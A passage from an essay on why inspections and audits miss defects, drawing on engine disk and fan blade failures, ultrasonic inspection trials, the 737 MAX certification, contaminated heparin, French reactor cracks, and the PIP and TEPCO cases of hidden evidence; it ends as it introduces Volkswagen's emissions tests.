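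The NTSB wrote that because the inspector found no crack, the disk was "considered to be free of flaws" and went back into service. That conclusion went well beyond the evidence, which was that one inspector had seen no glowing line. The disk's records also contained five earlier clean results, which must have made it look safe. General Electric's calculations suggested that the crack was normally large enough to detect at several of those inspections too, though the unusual metal around it may have made it harder to see. If inspectors kept overlooking the bore for the same reason, the six clean results were little better evidence of safety than a single one.

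A similar accident happened seven years later, on 6 July 1996, when a fan hub broke in the left engine of a Delta MD-88 as it began its take-off from Pensacola, Florida. Debris tore into the cabin and killed two passengers. According to the NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998), Delta's dye penetrant inspection had missed a detectable fatigue crack that started where the manufacturer damaged the metal while drilling a hole. The NTSB named a lack of redundancy in the inspection programme as a contributing cause. It also considered whether inspectors had become less vigilant because they did not expect to find a crack, which is hard to avoid when nearly every part is sound.

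### A crack recorded twice

Inspectors can also see the signal from a crack and decide it is harmless. On 13 February 2018 a fan blade broke in the right engine of United flight 1175, a Boeing 777 flying to Honolulu. The engine lost much of its outer casing, but the aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* traces the break to a fatigue crack that started on the inside wall of the hollow blade.

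Pratt & Whitney, which made the engine, had developed a method called thermal acoustic imaging to find such cracks. Sound makes the blade vibrate, the faces of any crack rub together, and a thermal sensor detects the heat. The company inspected this blade in 2010 and again in 2015. Both images showed a signal where the crack began, and the second signal was larger. Both times the inspectors attributed the signal to a flaw in the paint used for the test, which they noted as "paint" on the 2015 record, and let the blade return to service.

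The inspectors had reason to distrust their images. Afternoon sun through the windows created false signals, and in summer, workers from the hot shop floor who came into the air-conditioned room to cool off showed up on the scans. The inspectors also had little chance to learn which signals mattered. They had about 40 hours of on-the-job training, whereas certification in ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney offered a course on the method they used, but kept both inspectors out of it so they could clear a backlog of blades.

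The company avoided the usual certification rules by classing the method as a new and emerging technology, and still did so in 2018, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. When the inspectors rejected a blade, the engineers never told them whether it was cracked. The NTSB listed this lack of feedback as a contributing cause.

Paint was a plausible explanation for a single image, but much less so to anyone who compared the two images, because the same paint flaw would have had to appear in the same place five years apart and get bigger. After the incident, Pratt & Whitney reviewed its inspection records for all 9,606 blades.

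### The American piping trial

Accidents show that inspectors can miss large cracks, but not how often. Blind trials give an estimate because the organisers know where the defects are and can count the misses.

In 1981 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran a blind trial for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Seven three-person teams from commercial inspection companies inspected about 80 sections of welded reactor pipe with ultrasound. A full schedule was about 250 inspections in three weeks. The sections came in random order, and even the laboratory's observer did not know which were cracked. The organisers usually covered part of the pipe so that the team could reach the weld from only one side.

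Heasler and Doctor divided the welds into 3-inch (7.6 cm) lengths, some cracked and some sound, and counted how often the teams reported a crack in each. The unmarked sound lengths let them measure false alarms the same way as detections. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest groups of cracks in each material. Thermal fatigue cracks come from repeated heating and cooling, and stress corrosion cracks from chemical attack on metal under strain.

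| Material and type of crack | Side of the weld | Smallest cracks found | Largest cracks found | False alarms on sound weld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel with stainless lining, thermal fatigue | Near and far combined | 88% | 97% | 1% |
| Wrought stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Near | 17% | 59% | 3% |
| Wrought stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Far | 18% | 21% | 13% |
| Wrought stainless steel, stress corrosion | Near | 38% | 68% | 3% |
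| Wrought stainless steel, stress corrosion | Far | 8% | 16% | 13% |
| Cast stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Near | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Cast stainless steel, thermal fatigue | Far | 13% | 20% | 13% |

The inspection teams found nearly all the cracks in carbon steel but very few in cast stainless steel, which has coarse grains throughout. Heasler and Doctor concluded that inspecting stainless steel from the far side of the weld was little better than guessing.

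Suppose one weld length in ten has a crack from the largest group. In carbon steel, a clean result lowers the chance of a crack from 10% to 0.3%. In wrought stainless steel with a thermal fatigue crack on the far side, it lowers the chance only to 9.2%. Both inspections would produce the same entry in the plant's records unless someone also noted the material and the side.

As with the 777's fan blade, teams often recorded an echo from a crack and then judged it harmless. On the far side of wrought stainless steel, they recorded echoes from 59% of the largest thermal fatigue cracks but called only 21% of them cracks. An echo was weak evidence of a crack, though, because they also recorded echoes in 43% of the uncracked lengths of weld. If they had treated every echo as a crack, they would have found more cracks but also condemned those uncracked lengths.

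The laboratory also tried its own procedure, which required teams to assess any crack-like echo, however faint. The procedure had worked well in laboratory tests but made no significant difference to detection in the trial. Heasler and Doctor thought the teams had probably had too little time to learn it.

### PANI and PISC II

In 1997 Britain's Health and Safety Executive started the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry, or PANI. NDT stands for non-destructive testing, which covers both dye and ultrasound. Bainbridge and McGrath (2001), in *Non-Destructive Testing*, describe how 20 ultrasonic operators inspected five specially made pieces of pressure equipment and a scrapped boiler. All held a recognised qualification, and they had an average of 15 years' experience. The organisers later cut up the specially made pieces to check the defects.

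The manufactured pieces contained 20 defects that operators could find only with ultrasound. The 16 operators who inspected most of the pieces each found between 30% and 70% of the defects, with an average of 56%.

Detection depended heavily on the shape of the part. Operators found defects 98% of the time in a simple weld joining two plates edge to edge, but only 26% of the time in a weld joining a thin nozzle to a vessel. Part of the nozzle weld was unfused by design, and operators found it hard to tell its echo from that of a defect. The nozzle wall was also too thin to fall within the limits of the British standard on which their procedure was based.

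Two of the 20 defects were so clear that all 16 operators found them, while three others were each found by only one operator. If each operator had an independent 56% chance of finding a given defect, the chance that exactly one would find it would be about 1 in 25,000. The operators' misses were therefore far from independent. Bainbridge and McGrath suggest using several independent inspections to reduce random human errors. But, as with the six mechanics who shared an instrument, extra inspections would do little to catch a defect whose echo almost everyone misreads.

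The best inspectors would also have been hard to identify in advance. Three operators gave very similar accounts of the boiler, and these agreed well with what the organisers found when they cut it open. One of the three had considerable experience with that type of boiler, but the other two did not. Age, years of experience and qualifications did not distinguish the three from the other operators.

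PISC II, an international trial that ended in 1984, studied the much thicker steel of reactor vessels. It involved 50 teams in 15 countries, four test assemblies and 120 defects, according to Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*. The trial is especially useful for showing how changes in procedure affected detection.

One such change was a lower reporting threshold. The usual American procedure required inspectors to report only echoes at least 50% as strong as a reference echo. Lowering the threshold to 20% raised the detection rate, and inspectors correctly rejected more of the serious defects. But operators who had accepted a vessel under the 50% rule would see many new echoes at the next inspection and have to investigate them. Crutzen suggested that they might limit the more sensitive search to the areas that matter most for the vessel's strength.

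Another was to add a probe that sent sound into the steel at a shallower angle, 70 degrees from the vertical. This helped most with cracks near the surface, which are particularly dangerous. On one assembly, teams that used a 35% threshold with extra probes found as many defects as teams that used a 10% threshold without them. Probes at 45 and 70 degrees worked well together because each could find defects that the other detected poorly.

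Some teams combined standard and advanced techniques and got nearly perfect results. Most of them needed several weeks to process their data and had highly trained scientists to interpret it. One team that did routine plant inspections was much quicker. It scanned a reactor nozzle in under an hour and got good results.

Finding a crack does not help much if the inspector judges it too small to matter. In PANI, 75% of inspectors underestimated an 8.3 mm crack that went a third of the way through the wall. In the American piping trial, the teams' depth measurements had little relation to the true depths. PISC II found that inspectors were most likely to underestimate large cracks near the inner surface of the vessel. In each case, the plant could have kept the part in service even after the inspector reported the crack.

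### Test pieces and real parts

These detection rates are decades old and do not describe the equipment inspectors use now. They also depend on the organisers' choices, including which defects to use. Organisers need to know where the defects are, so they usually have to make them, as AI researchers do when they plant defects in models. The American piping trial compared cracks grown in the laboratory with simple machined notches. From the near side of wrought stainless steel, teams found 54% of medium-sized notches, 27% of thermal fatigue cracks and 68% of stress corrosion cracks. A trial that used only notches would have overstated the detection rate for thermal fatigue cracks by a factor of two and understated the rate for stress corrosion cracks.

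The organisers had expected the two types of crack to be about equally hard to find. The hardest defects to find in PISC II were smooth cracks with sharp edges. Crutzen reports that artificial cracks of this kind gave echoes similar to those from real fatigue cracks, which makes the results for them more convincing.

The size and position of the defects can matter as much as the skill of the inspectors. Detection rates in a later PISC trial were 67% to 96%, well above those in PANI, but the PISC defects were larger and were in a thick, flat plate with a simple weld. Bainbridge and McGrath judged the two sets of results consistent after allowing for these differences. They also noted that most of PANI's defects were near or above the size that the American code allows, so the low scores did not come only from trivial flaws.

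The scoring rule can also change the result. Some cracks in the carbon steel pipes lay almost on the centre line of the weld, so a small error in position could put a team's report on the wrong side. For one group of these cracks, teams scored 63% if the report had to be on the correct side and 97% if either side counted. Heasler and Doctor used the more generous rule, which seems right for deciding whether a weld needs repair, but not for telling the repair crew where to cut.

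Inspectors know they are taking part in a trial, which is harder to correct for. Most of the test pieces in the piping trial had cracks, and all but one of the welds in PANI's specially made pieces had defects. A United inspector looking at the bore of a fan disk had almost no reason to expect a defect. People who expect defects probably search harder and are quicker to report them.

In the piping trial, teams inspecting wrought stainless steel reported false alarms at a rate equivalent to about 20 for every 25 large pipe welds, while reports from real plants suggested that false alarms were uncommon. Heasler and Doctor acknowledged that inspectors may make decisions differently in a trial. If inspectors are more reluctant to report a crack in a plant than in a trial, they will also miss more real cracks there.

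Some teams in the piping trial also had to work in radiation clothing and awkward positions, which had no significant effect on detection. Heasler and Doctor thought highly motivated teams could cope with the discomfort, but inspectors on a routine shift may be less motivated. But the teams in the trial also worked eleven-hour days, six days a week, which could have made their results worse than usual.

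For these reasons, comparisons within a trial are more reliable than its overall detection rate. Most teams in the piping trial inspected both carbon steel and cast stainless steel, and they knew both were tests. Expecting to find cracks may have raised all their scores, but it cannot explain why they found 97% of the largest cracks in carbon steel and 10% in cast stainless steel.

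## Checking the wrong property or only the parts that changed

The organisers of the piping trials told the teams what to look for, but in ordinary work someone must first decide which defects to look for and which parts to examine. If that decision leaves out the real hazard, even excellent inspectors will almost certainly miss it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a version with larger engines, and the FAA treated it as a change to the existing approval instead of as a new aircraft. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the parts it changes, and any parts those changes affect, meet current regulations, with some exceptions, but it does not have to reassess the rest. This saves a lot of work on parts that have flown safely for decades, but it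 depends on correctly judging which parts a change affects.

One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. The aviation news service AIN (2020) reported that the FAA therefore did not review it in detail and concentrated on the engines, landing gear and spoilers (panels on the wings). Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing also gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, which allowed it to avoid more complex assessments.

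In 2016, flight tests showed that the 737 Max handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to push the nose down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the company did not send the FAA documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Soon afterwards the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals. Insurance Journal reported that the official who approved the removal told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change.

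Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. All 346 people on board died, and regulators grounded the model worldwide for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. The FAA then asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

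Both accidents appeared to involve the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS relied on this sensor, so a false reading could make it push the nose down unnecessarily. But Boeing had not changed the sensor since the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how it worked, so under the rule the sensor needed no new assessment. The panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

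Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move it a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The panel found no studies to support those times, but it found several in which pilots took much longer, including one of working airline pilots. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming, while airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. Nobody had marked MCAS as needing extra study of how pilots would cope with it, so Boeing didn't test this.

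The panel also questioned Boeing's numerical safety assessment. Boeing had to show that the chance of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by one in 1,000 because the aircraft would seldom be in certain flight conditions. With that factor, MCAS could fail 1,000 times as often and still meet the target. The panel said this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which test flights to make.

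The documents made these weaknesses hard to notice. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

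The FAA had also delegated much of the work. Like most aviation authorities, it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. It initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS to review itself, but later delegated those too. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners.

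The panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review of the Boeing 737 MAX concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It found that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or the demands on pilots. Boeing showed that each change met the applicable regulations, but much of the analysis of risks and failures considered only individual changes. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, also found that both organisations had followed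 the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood the flight-control software MCAS.

The rule was only partly to blame, because it would still have given a well-informed regulator a good chance of finding the danger. MCAS was itself a change, so it was within the scope of the inspection even though the sensor was not. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

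### Heparin

Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots, and hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains of varying length, so a laboratory cannot check for one exact molecule. The standard American potency test instead compared the drug's effect on clotting in sheep plasma with that of a reference sample.

In late 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began to fall ill after receiving heparin, often with low blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath within half an hour. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., 2008) identified 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states between 19 November and the end of January. Every facility with cases had used Baxter Healthcare's heparin, compared with 4.3% of the facilities without cases. By April 2008 the US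 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reports of 81 deaths since the start of 2007 among patients given heparin who had allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. These reports did not establish how many of the deaths the drug had caused.

*Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (Guerrini et al., 2008) identified the contaminant. It was a chemically modified form of chondroitin sulfate, a sugar chain from animal cartilage that many people take for their joints. The extra sulfate groups made it resemble heparin. It also slowed clotting, though more weakly than heparin, so it contributed to the potency test result.

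Suppose pure heparin has a potency of 180 units per milligram, the contaminant has 40, and a batch needs at least 140 to pass. A batch that is one-quarter contaminant has a potency of 0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 40, or 145, and passes. Even a perfectly accurate test would pass this batch, because many different mixtures have the same potency. Testing more vials would not help either, because the contaminant could be in every one.

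The contaminated heparin caused harm through a property that the potency test did not measure. *Contaminated Heparin Associated with Adverse Clinical Events and Activation of the Contact System* (Kishimoto et al., 2008) reports that the contaminant activated an enzyme in human plasma that leads to the release of bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. Blood pressure fell in pigs given the contaminant.

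Two methods that examine a sample's chemical make-up exposed the contaminant. Nuclear magnetic resonance records signals that depend on how a sample's atoms are arranged, and the contaminant produced a signal that pure heparin did not. Capillary electrophoresis uses a voltage to draw molecules through a thin tube, where heparin and the contaminant separate because they move at different speeds. The FDA published both methods in March 2008 so manufacturers could screen their supplies. The United States Pharmacopeia later replaced the sheep-plasma test with one that measures a more specific effect of heparin, which the contaminant barely produces.

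Laboratories already had both techniques, but the routine standard did not require them to look for this substance. That was understandable because the contaminant does not occur naturally in pig intestines, but less so if the standard was also meant to guard against fraud. The modified chondroitin was far cheaper than heparin, and many investigators suspected that someone had added it on purpose. When a public test measures only one property, anyone adulterating the drug knows which property a substitute needs to pass.

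### Cracks in French reactors

The French case started with a lucky find in 2021, when EDF, the company that runs France's nuclear power stations, was checking pipe welds at a reactor called Civaux 1 for thermal fatigue cracks. EDF does these ultrasonic checks on certain welds during an outage every ten years. The welds were in the safety injection system, which pumps water containing boron into the reactor after a major leak to cool the core and suppress the nuclear reaction.

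Inspectors detected *indications*, echoes that might come from a defect, near welds on the bends of these pipes. EDF cut out the affected sections and sent them to a laboratory, which found stress corrosion cracking instead. *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (ASN, 2022), a notice from the French nuclear regulator, calls the cracking unexpected. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), a presentation to American regulators, says the first cracks were "accidentally discovered".

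Engineers had already found stress corrosion elsewhere in French reactors. But they regarded these pipes as resistant because they were stainless steel, according to ASN's report for 2022. Earlier French cases in stainless steel pipes had occurred between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can differ from that in the rest of the circuit, according to Simon. The inspection programme therefore concentrated on thermal fatigue.

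This choice affected both where inspectors looked and how they interpreted what they saw. The ultrasonic method was less effective at detecting stress corrosion, and ASN said that this might have led inspectors to class echoes from such cracks as spurious. Inspectors had recorded indications at both Chooz reactors during earlier ten-yearly checks and classed them as spurious. EDF shut both reactors down to check again, and the first results from Chooz B2 showed indications similar to those at Civaux.

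The inspectors of the 777's fan blade had also seen a signal and attributed it to something harmless. At Chooz, though, the method was designed for a different kind of crack, so better training in it might not have helped. Some earlier clean results may also have been correct. EDF (2023) said that its previous ten-yearly check of Civaux 1, in 2011, had identified no defects. The cracks may have been present but undetected, or they may have formed or grown later.

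EDF shut down all four reactors of the same design as Civaux 1, brought forward outages at others, and re-examined old inspection records for echoes that inspectors might have dismissed. In 2022 it developed an ultrasonic method that could measure crack depth. By February 2024, according to Simon, EDF had made 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks more than 2 mm deep. The pipe walls were 20 to 25 mm thick, and engineers calculated that a crack could threaten a pipe once it was about 5 to 7 mm deep. EDF replaced the pipes where it found cracks that serious.

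The assumption that the cracks would stay shallow also failed during this search. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* records that in February 2022 EDF gave the regulator data suggesting that the cracks would spread through only a limited thickness of the wall, and that the regulator asked for more analysis. There was a physical reason to expect shallow cracks, because the stresses left in a typical weld as it cools can stop a crack about a quarter of the way through. But in early 2023 EDF found a crack 23 mm deep at another reactor, Penly 1.

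The plant's builders had ground out a flaw in that weld and rewelded it, which can change the stresses that would otherwise stop a crack. Simon reported that every crack at least 6 mm deep was in a weld repaired this way, although many other repaired welds had no cracks. According to ASN, EDF could no longer demonstrate that the Penly pipe was strong enough. The crack harmed no one, and the reactor's safety case allowed for one of these pipes breaking.

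Inspectors now searching for corrosion also found thermal fatigue cracks up to 12 mm deep, in welds that engineers had not thought the most vulnerable to such cracking. The theory behind the original programme was therefore incomplete even for thermal fatigue, the defect the programme was meant to find.

For 2023 to 2025, EDF planned to check every repaired weld in the two affected pipe systems, and to sample other welds most heavily where engineers expected corrosion. The plan also included a minimum number of welds in pipes where they did not expect corrosion, to test that expectation. If EDF found no cracks in 30 randomly chosen welds from those pipes, it could rule out only a cracking rate above about 10% by the rule of three, even if the new method detected every crack.

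### Epistemic accidents

There were reasonable grounds to believe that these pipes would resist corrosion, and EDF discovered the mistake before a pipe broke. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) defines an "epistemic accident" as one caused by a technical assumption that was wrong, even though people had good reasons to hold it at the time. In such cases, no reasonable inspection of the period would have looked for the defect, because the people planning inspections shared the assumption.

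Downer starts from the fact that every test simplifies the world. Engineers cannot reproduce everything that will happen to an aircraft over decades, so they use their current theories to choose which conditions matter. If a theory is wrong about what matters, the test can leave out the same thing that the designers overlooked, and the aircraft will pass.

Downer distinguishes epistemic accidents from the "normal accidents" described by another sociologist, Charles Perrow, in which several minor faults happen to combine in a way nobody could have predicted. The same normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, but an epistemic accident will probably happen again until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind it. Engineers can also learn a lot from epistemic accidents. Downer expects them to be more common in highly innovative technology, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

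His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot (5.5 m) section of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft with the other 94 people on board.

The fuselage's metal panels overlapped at the edges, where glue and three rows of rivets held them together. On early 737s the glue sometimes bonded poorly. Moisture then got in and corroded the joint, and the rivets had to carry loads meant for the glue. Small fatigue cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes.

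Engineers knew such cracks could form, but they thought they had two safeguards. They expected cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. The skin was also divided into 10-inch (25 cm) squares by metal strips called tear straps. If a crack did break through, the straps were meant to turn the tear aside, so that a small flap of skin would open and release the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches (about 1 m). On Flight 243, many small cracks in a row suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

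Boeing had tested both safeguards. It thought debris from a broken engine would cause the largest tears, so it drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice as many times as the plane was designed to fly, and no major cracks appeared. The Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights. It was 19 years old, had flawed joints and had spent its service life in warm, salty air, whereas the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory.

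The inspection history in the FAA's *Boeing 737-200* is the strongest evidence against Downer's reading. Airlines had reported corrosion since 1970 in the joints that run along the fuselage, and in 1974 Boeing advised them to check for fatigue cracks as well. By 1987 inspectors had found cracks in several of these joints, including one at the same height as the joint that later failed, but on the other side of the aircraft. Boeing's bulletin that year covered all of the joints, but the FAA made checks compulsory only for the uppermost pair, known as stringer 4. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had considered where cracks were statistically most likely and how much work the inspections would take.

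Flight 243's fuselage failed at stringer 10 on the left side, outside the area where inspection was compulsory. The mechanics had also missed cracks inside that area. Aloha had inspected and repaired the right-hand joint at stringer 4, but investigators found cracks there after the accident. Their analysis showed that the required eddy current inspection, which uses a magnetic field to find cracks in metal, could have detected them at the time. The records were too poor to show whether Aloha had done that inspection badly or not at all. One passenger remembered that, while boarding, she had seen a crack in the joint that later failed, but she had not told the crew.

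The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. It also criticises the FAA for not requiring inspection of all the joints that Boeing had proposed inspecting. Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that any airline's maintenance looks messy under close investigation. In his view, the warning signs stood out only once engineers knew what to look for.

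That reply explains some of the signs better than others. Before the accident, engineers do not seem to have understood how suddenly a row of small cracks could join up and make the tear straps ineffective. But mechanics did not need to understand this to check the joint at stringer 10, as Boeing advised, or to find the cracks at stringer 4, where a check was compulsory. They would have had to repair those cracks even if they had thought any rupture would be harmless.

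Downer accepts that readers may dispute the example, and says that he uses Aloha more as an illustration than as evidence. He argues that if some accidents result from mistaken beliefs, and even the best-supported beliefs are uncertain, then some accidents must be epistemic. This makes it plausible that such accidents happen but doesn't show how often, and Downer says that many accidents, perhaps most, are of other kinds. At Aloha, the mistaken belief seems to have contributed to the accident partly by making inspection look less urgent. When the industry drew up a programme of extra inspections for ageing 737s, it left out the thin fuselage skin, reasoning that any serious damage there would be obvious.

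## When the inspected company controls the evidence

Nobody at EDF hid the pipe cracks from the inspectors. In other cases, people at the inspected company knew about the defect and could influence which places, documents or behaviour the inspector saw. The formula for q, the probability of finding the defect, then fails, and q can be close to zero even when coverage is high.

Suppose a mechanic checks 360 of the 400 rivet holes in a wing panel, using an instrument that finds 95% of cracks. The chance of finding a crack if there is one, q, is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and a clean result should lower the chance of a crack from 10% to 1.6%. But suppose the airline always knows which hole is cracked and makes sure it is among the 40 that the mechanic skips. Then q is zero, and the chance of a crack after a clean result is still 10%. If the airline knows which hole is cracked only half the time,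 and hides it whenever it knows, q is 43% and the chance is 6%. In all three cases, the mechanic would report checking 360 of the 400 holes and finding no cracks.

The formula works again if the mechanic picks the holes at random and the airline cannot interfere. Even 40 holes picked that way would be more informative than 360 picked by an airline with something to hide.

### PIP breast implants

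The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet medical standards. It sold nearly a million of these implants between 2001 and 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 had their implants removed.

European law required a *notified body*, a government-authorised organisation that certifies medical devices, to assess the implants. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes the task as assessing PIP's quality system for design, manufacture and final checks, and examining the design file. According to Medical Xpress (2015), TÜV maintained that checking the implants themselves was never its job.

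TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. Notified bodies could make surprise visits at the time but did not do so routinely, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can hide evidence before they arrive.

Like the six clean inspections of United 232's fan disk, the repeated clean audits of PIP probably gave little more assurance than a single one, because the auditors kept examining a quality system that the company could present as it liked.

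PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), they might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. A company that sells 10,000 implants of 300 grams each needs three tonnes of gel. If it has bought only one tonne, the rest must have come from somewhere else. A dishonest company could forge its invoices, but an auditor could compare them with the supplier's own records.

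Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have made this check. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV liable, and CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* says the court criticised it for ignoring the quantities of raw material. German courts had consistently ruled in TÜV's favour, according to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015.

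The European Union's Court of Justice considered the question in 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that the court found notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) notes that the court saw protecting patients as the purpose of the notified bodies' role, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue.

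In 2018 the Cour de cassation rejected the reasoning that had cleared TÜV and treated its failure to review the purchase records as a fault. In a May ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) held that a notified body must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced, if there are signs that a device does not comply. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* instead emphasises that the court quashed all or part of three appeal judgments and sent the case to another court in Lyon.

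The duty the courts described begins only when there are signs of a problem. It protects poorly against a company that hides those signs, unless the certifier routinely checks evidence the company cannot easily manipulate.

### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

Inspectors found many cracks in nuclear reactors run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), but the company hid the cracks from the government. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* reviews 29 suspect cases and accepts that the company acted improperly in 16. Most of these involved the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the reactor core and directs the flow of water. For several reactors, the English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks in the shroud, but the Japanese version left them out.

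TEPCO also falsified dates. It told the ministry that it had discovered cracks in pump pipes at Fukushima Daiichi 1 in November 1996, when it had found them in September. In 1993, inspectors had found a crack at the same reactor in equipment that sprays emergency cooling water onto the core. The company fitted four clamps and painted them black so that nobody would notice them.

At Fukushima Daiichi 2, TEPCO reported and repaired only some of the shroud cracks that inspectors found in 1994. When government inspectors came in 1998 after an anonymous tip, the company had already replaced the shroud, and it used a metal plate to hide the cracks in the old one. It also had descriptions of the cracks deleted from the English report to match the Japanese version.

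Better crack detection would have done little to help the ministry. If TEPCO's inspectors had found 90% of the cracks but the company had reported only 10% of those, the ministry would have learned of 9% of the cracks.

TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* begins in July 2000, when the ministry phoned the company to ask about a report on cracks from 1989. The ministry had a whistleblower, but for more than a year it mostly questioned TEPCO, the company under suspicion. It did not contact General Electric (GE), whose staff had worked on the inspections, until November 2001, according to a source quoted in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. TEPCO had destroyed some of its records a year after the inspections, but GE still had copies.

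In May 2002 GE told TEPCO about 24 more possible cases. The regulator and TEPCO made the affair public on 29 August, and within days TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president and three other senior figures would resign. The regulator ordered all the utilities to inspect their own plants (The Japan Times, *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup*, 2002), so it still relied on the companies to report what they found.

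More cracks came to light, including some at two other utilities' plants, but not all of them had been hidden. According to The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003), the regulator acknowledged that inspections in 2001 had found streaky patterns that it failed to identify as cracks.

According to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*, the regulator maintained that the falsified records had not made the reactors unsafe. But TEPCO had to shut reactors down to inspect them again, and by the summer of 2003 the Tokyo region was critically short of electricity.

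In a more serious deception, TEPCO covered up the results of an airtightness test at a regular inspection that government inspectors also attend, according to the news report *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*. In 2007 the company admitted falsifying data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*, so the 29 cases from 2002 were only part of the problem.

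### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators measure a car's exhaust while its wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, which in the main American test covers 17.8 km in about 31 minutes. The schedule is public so that anyone can repeat the test, but publishing it also lets a manufacturer program a car to detect when it is being tested.

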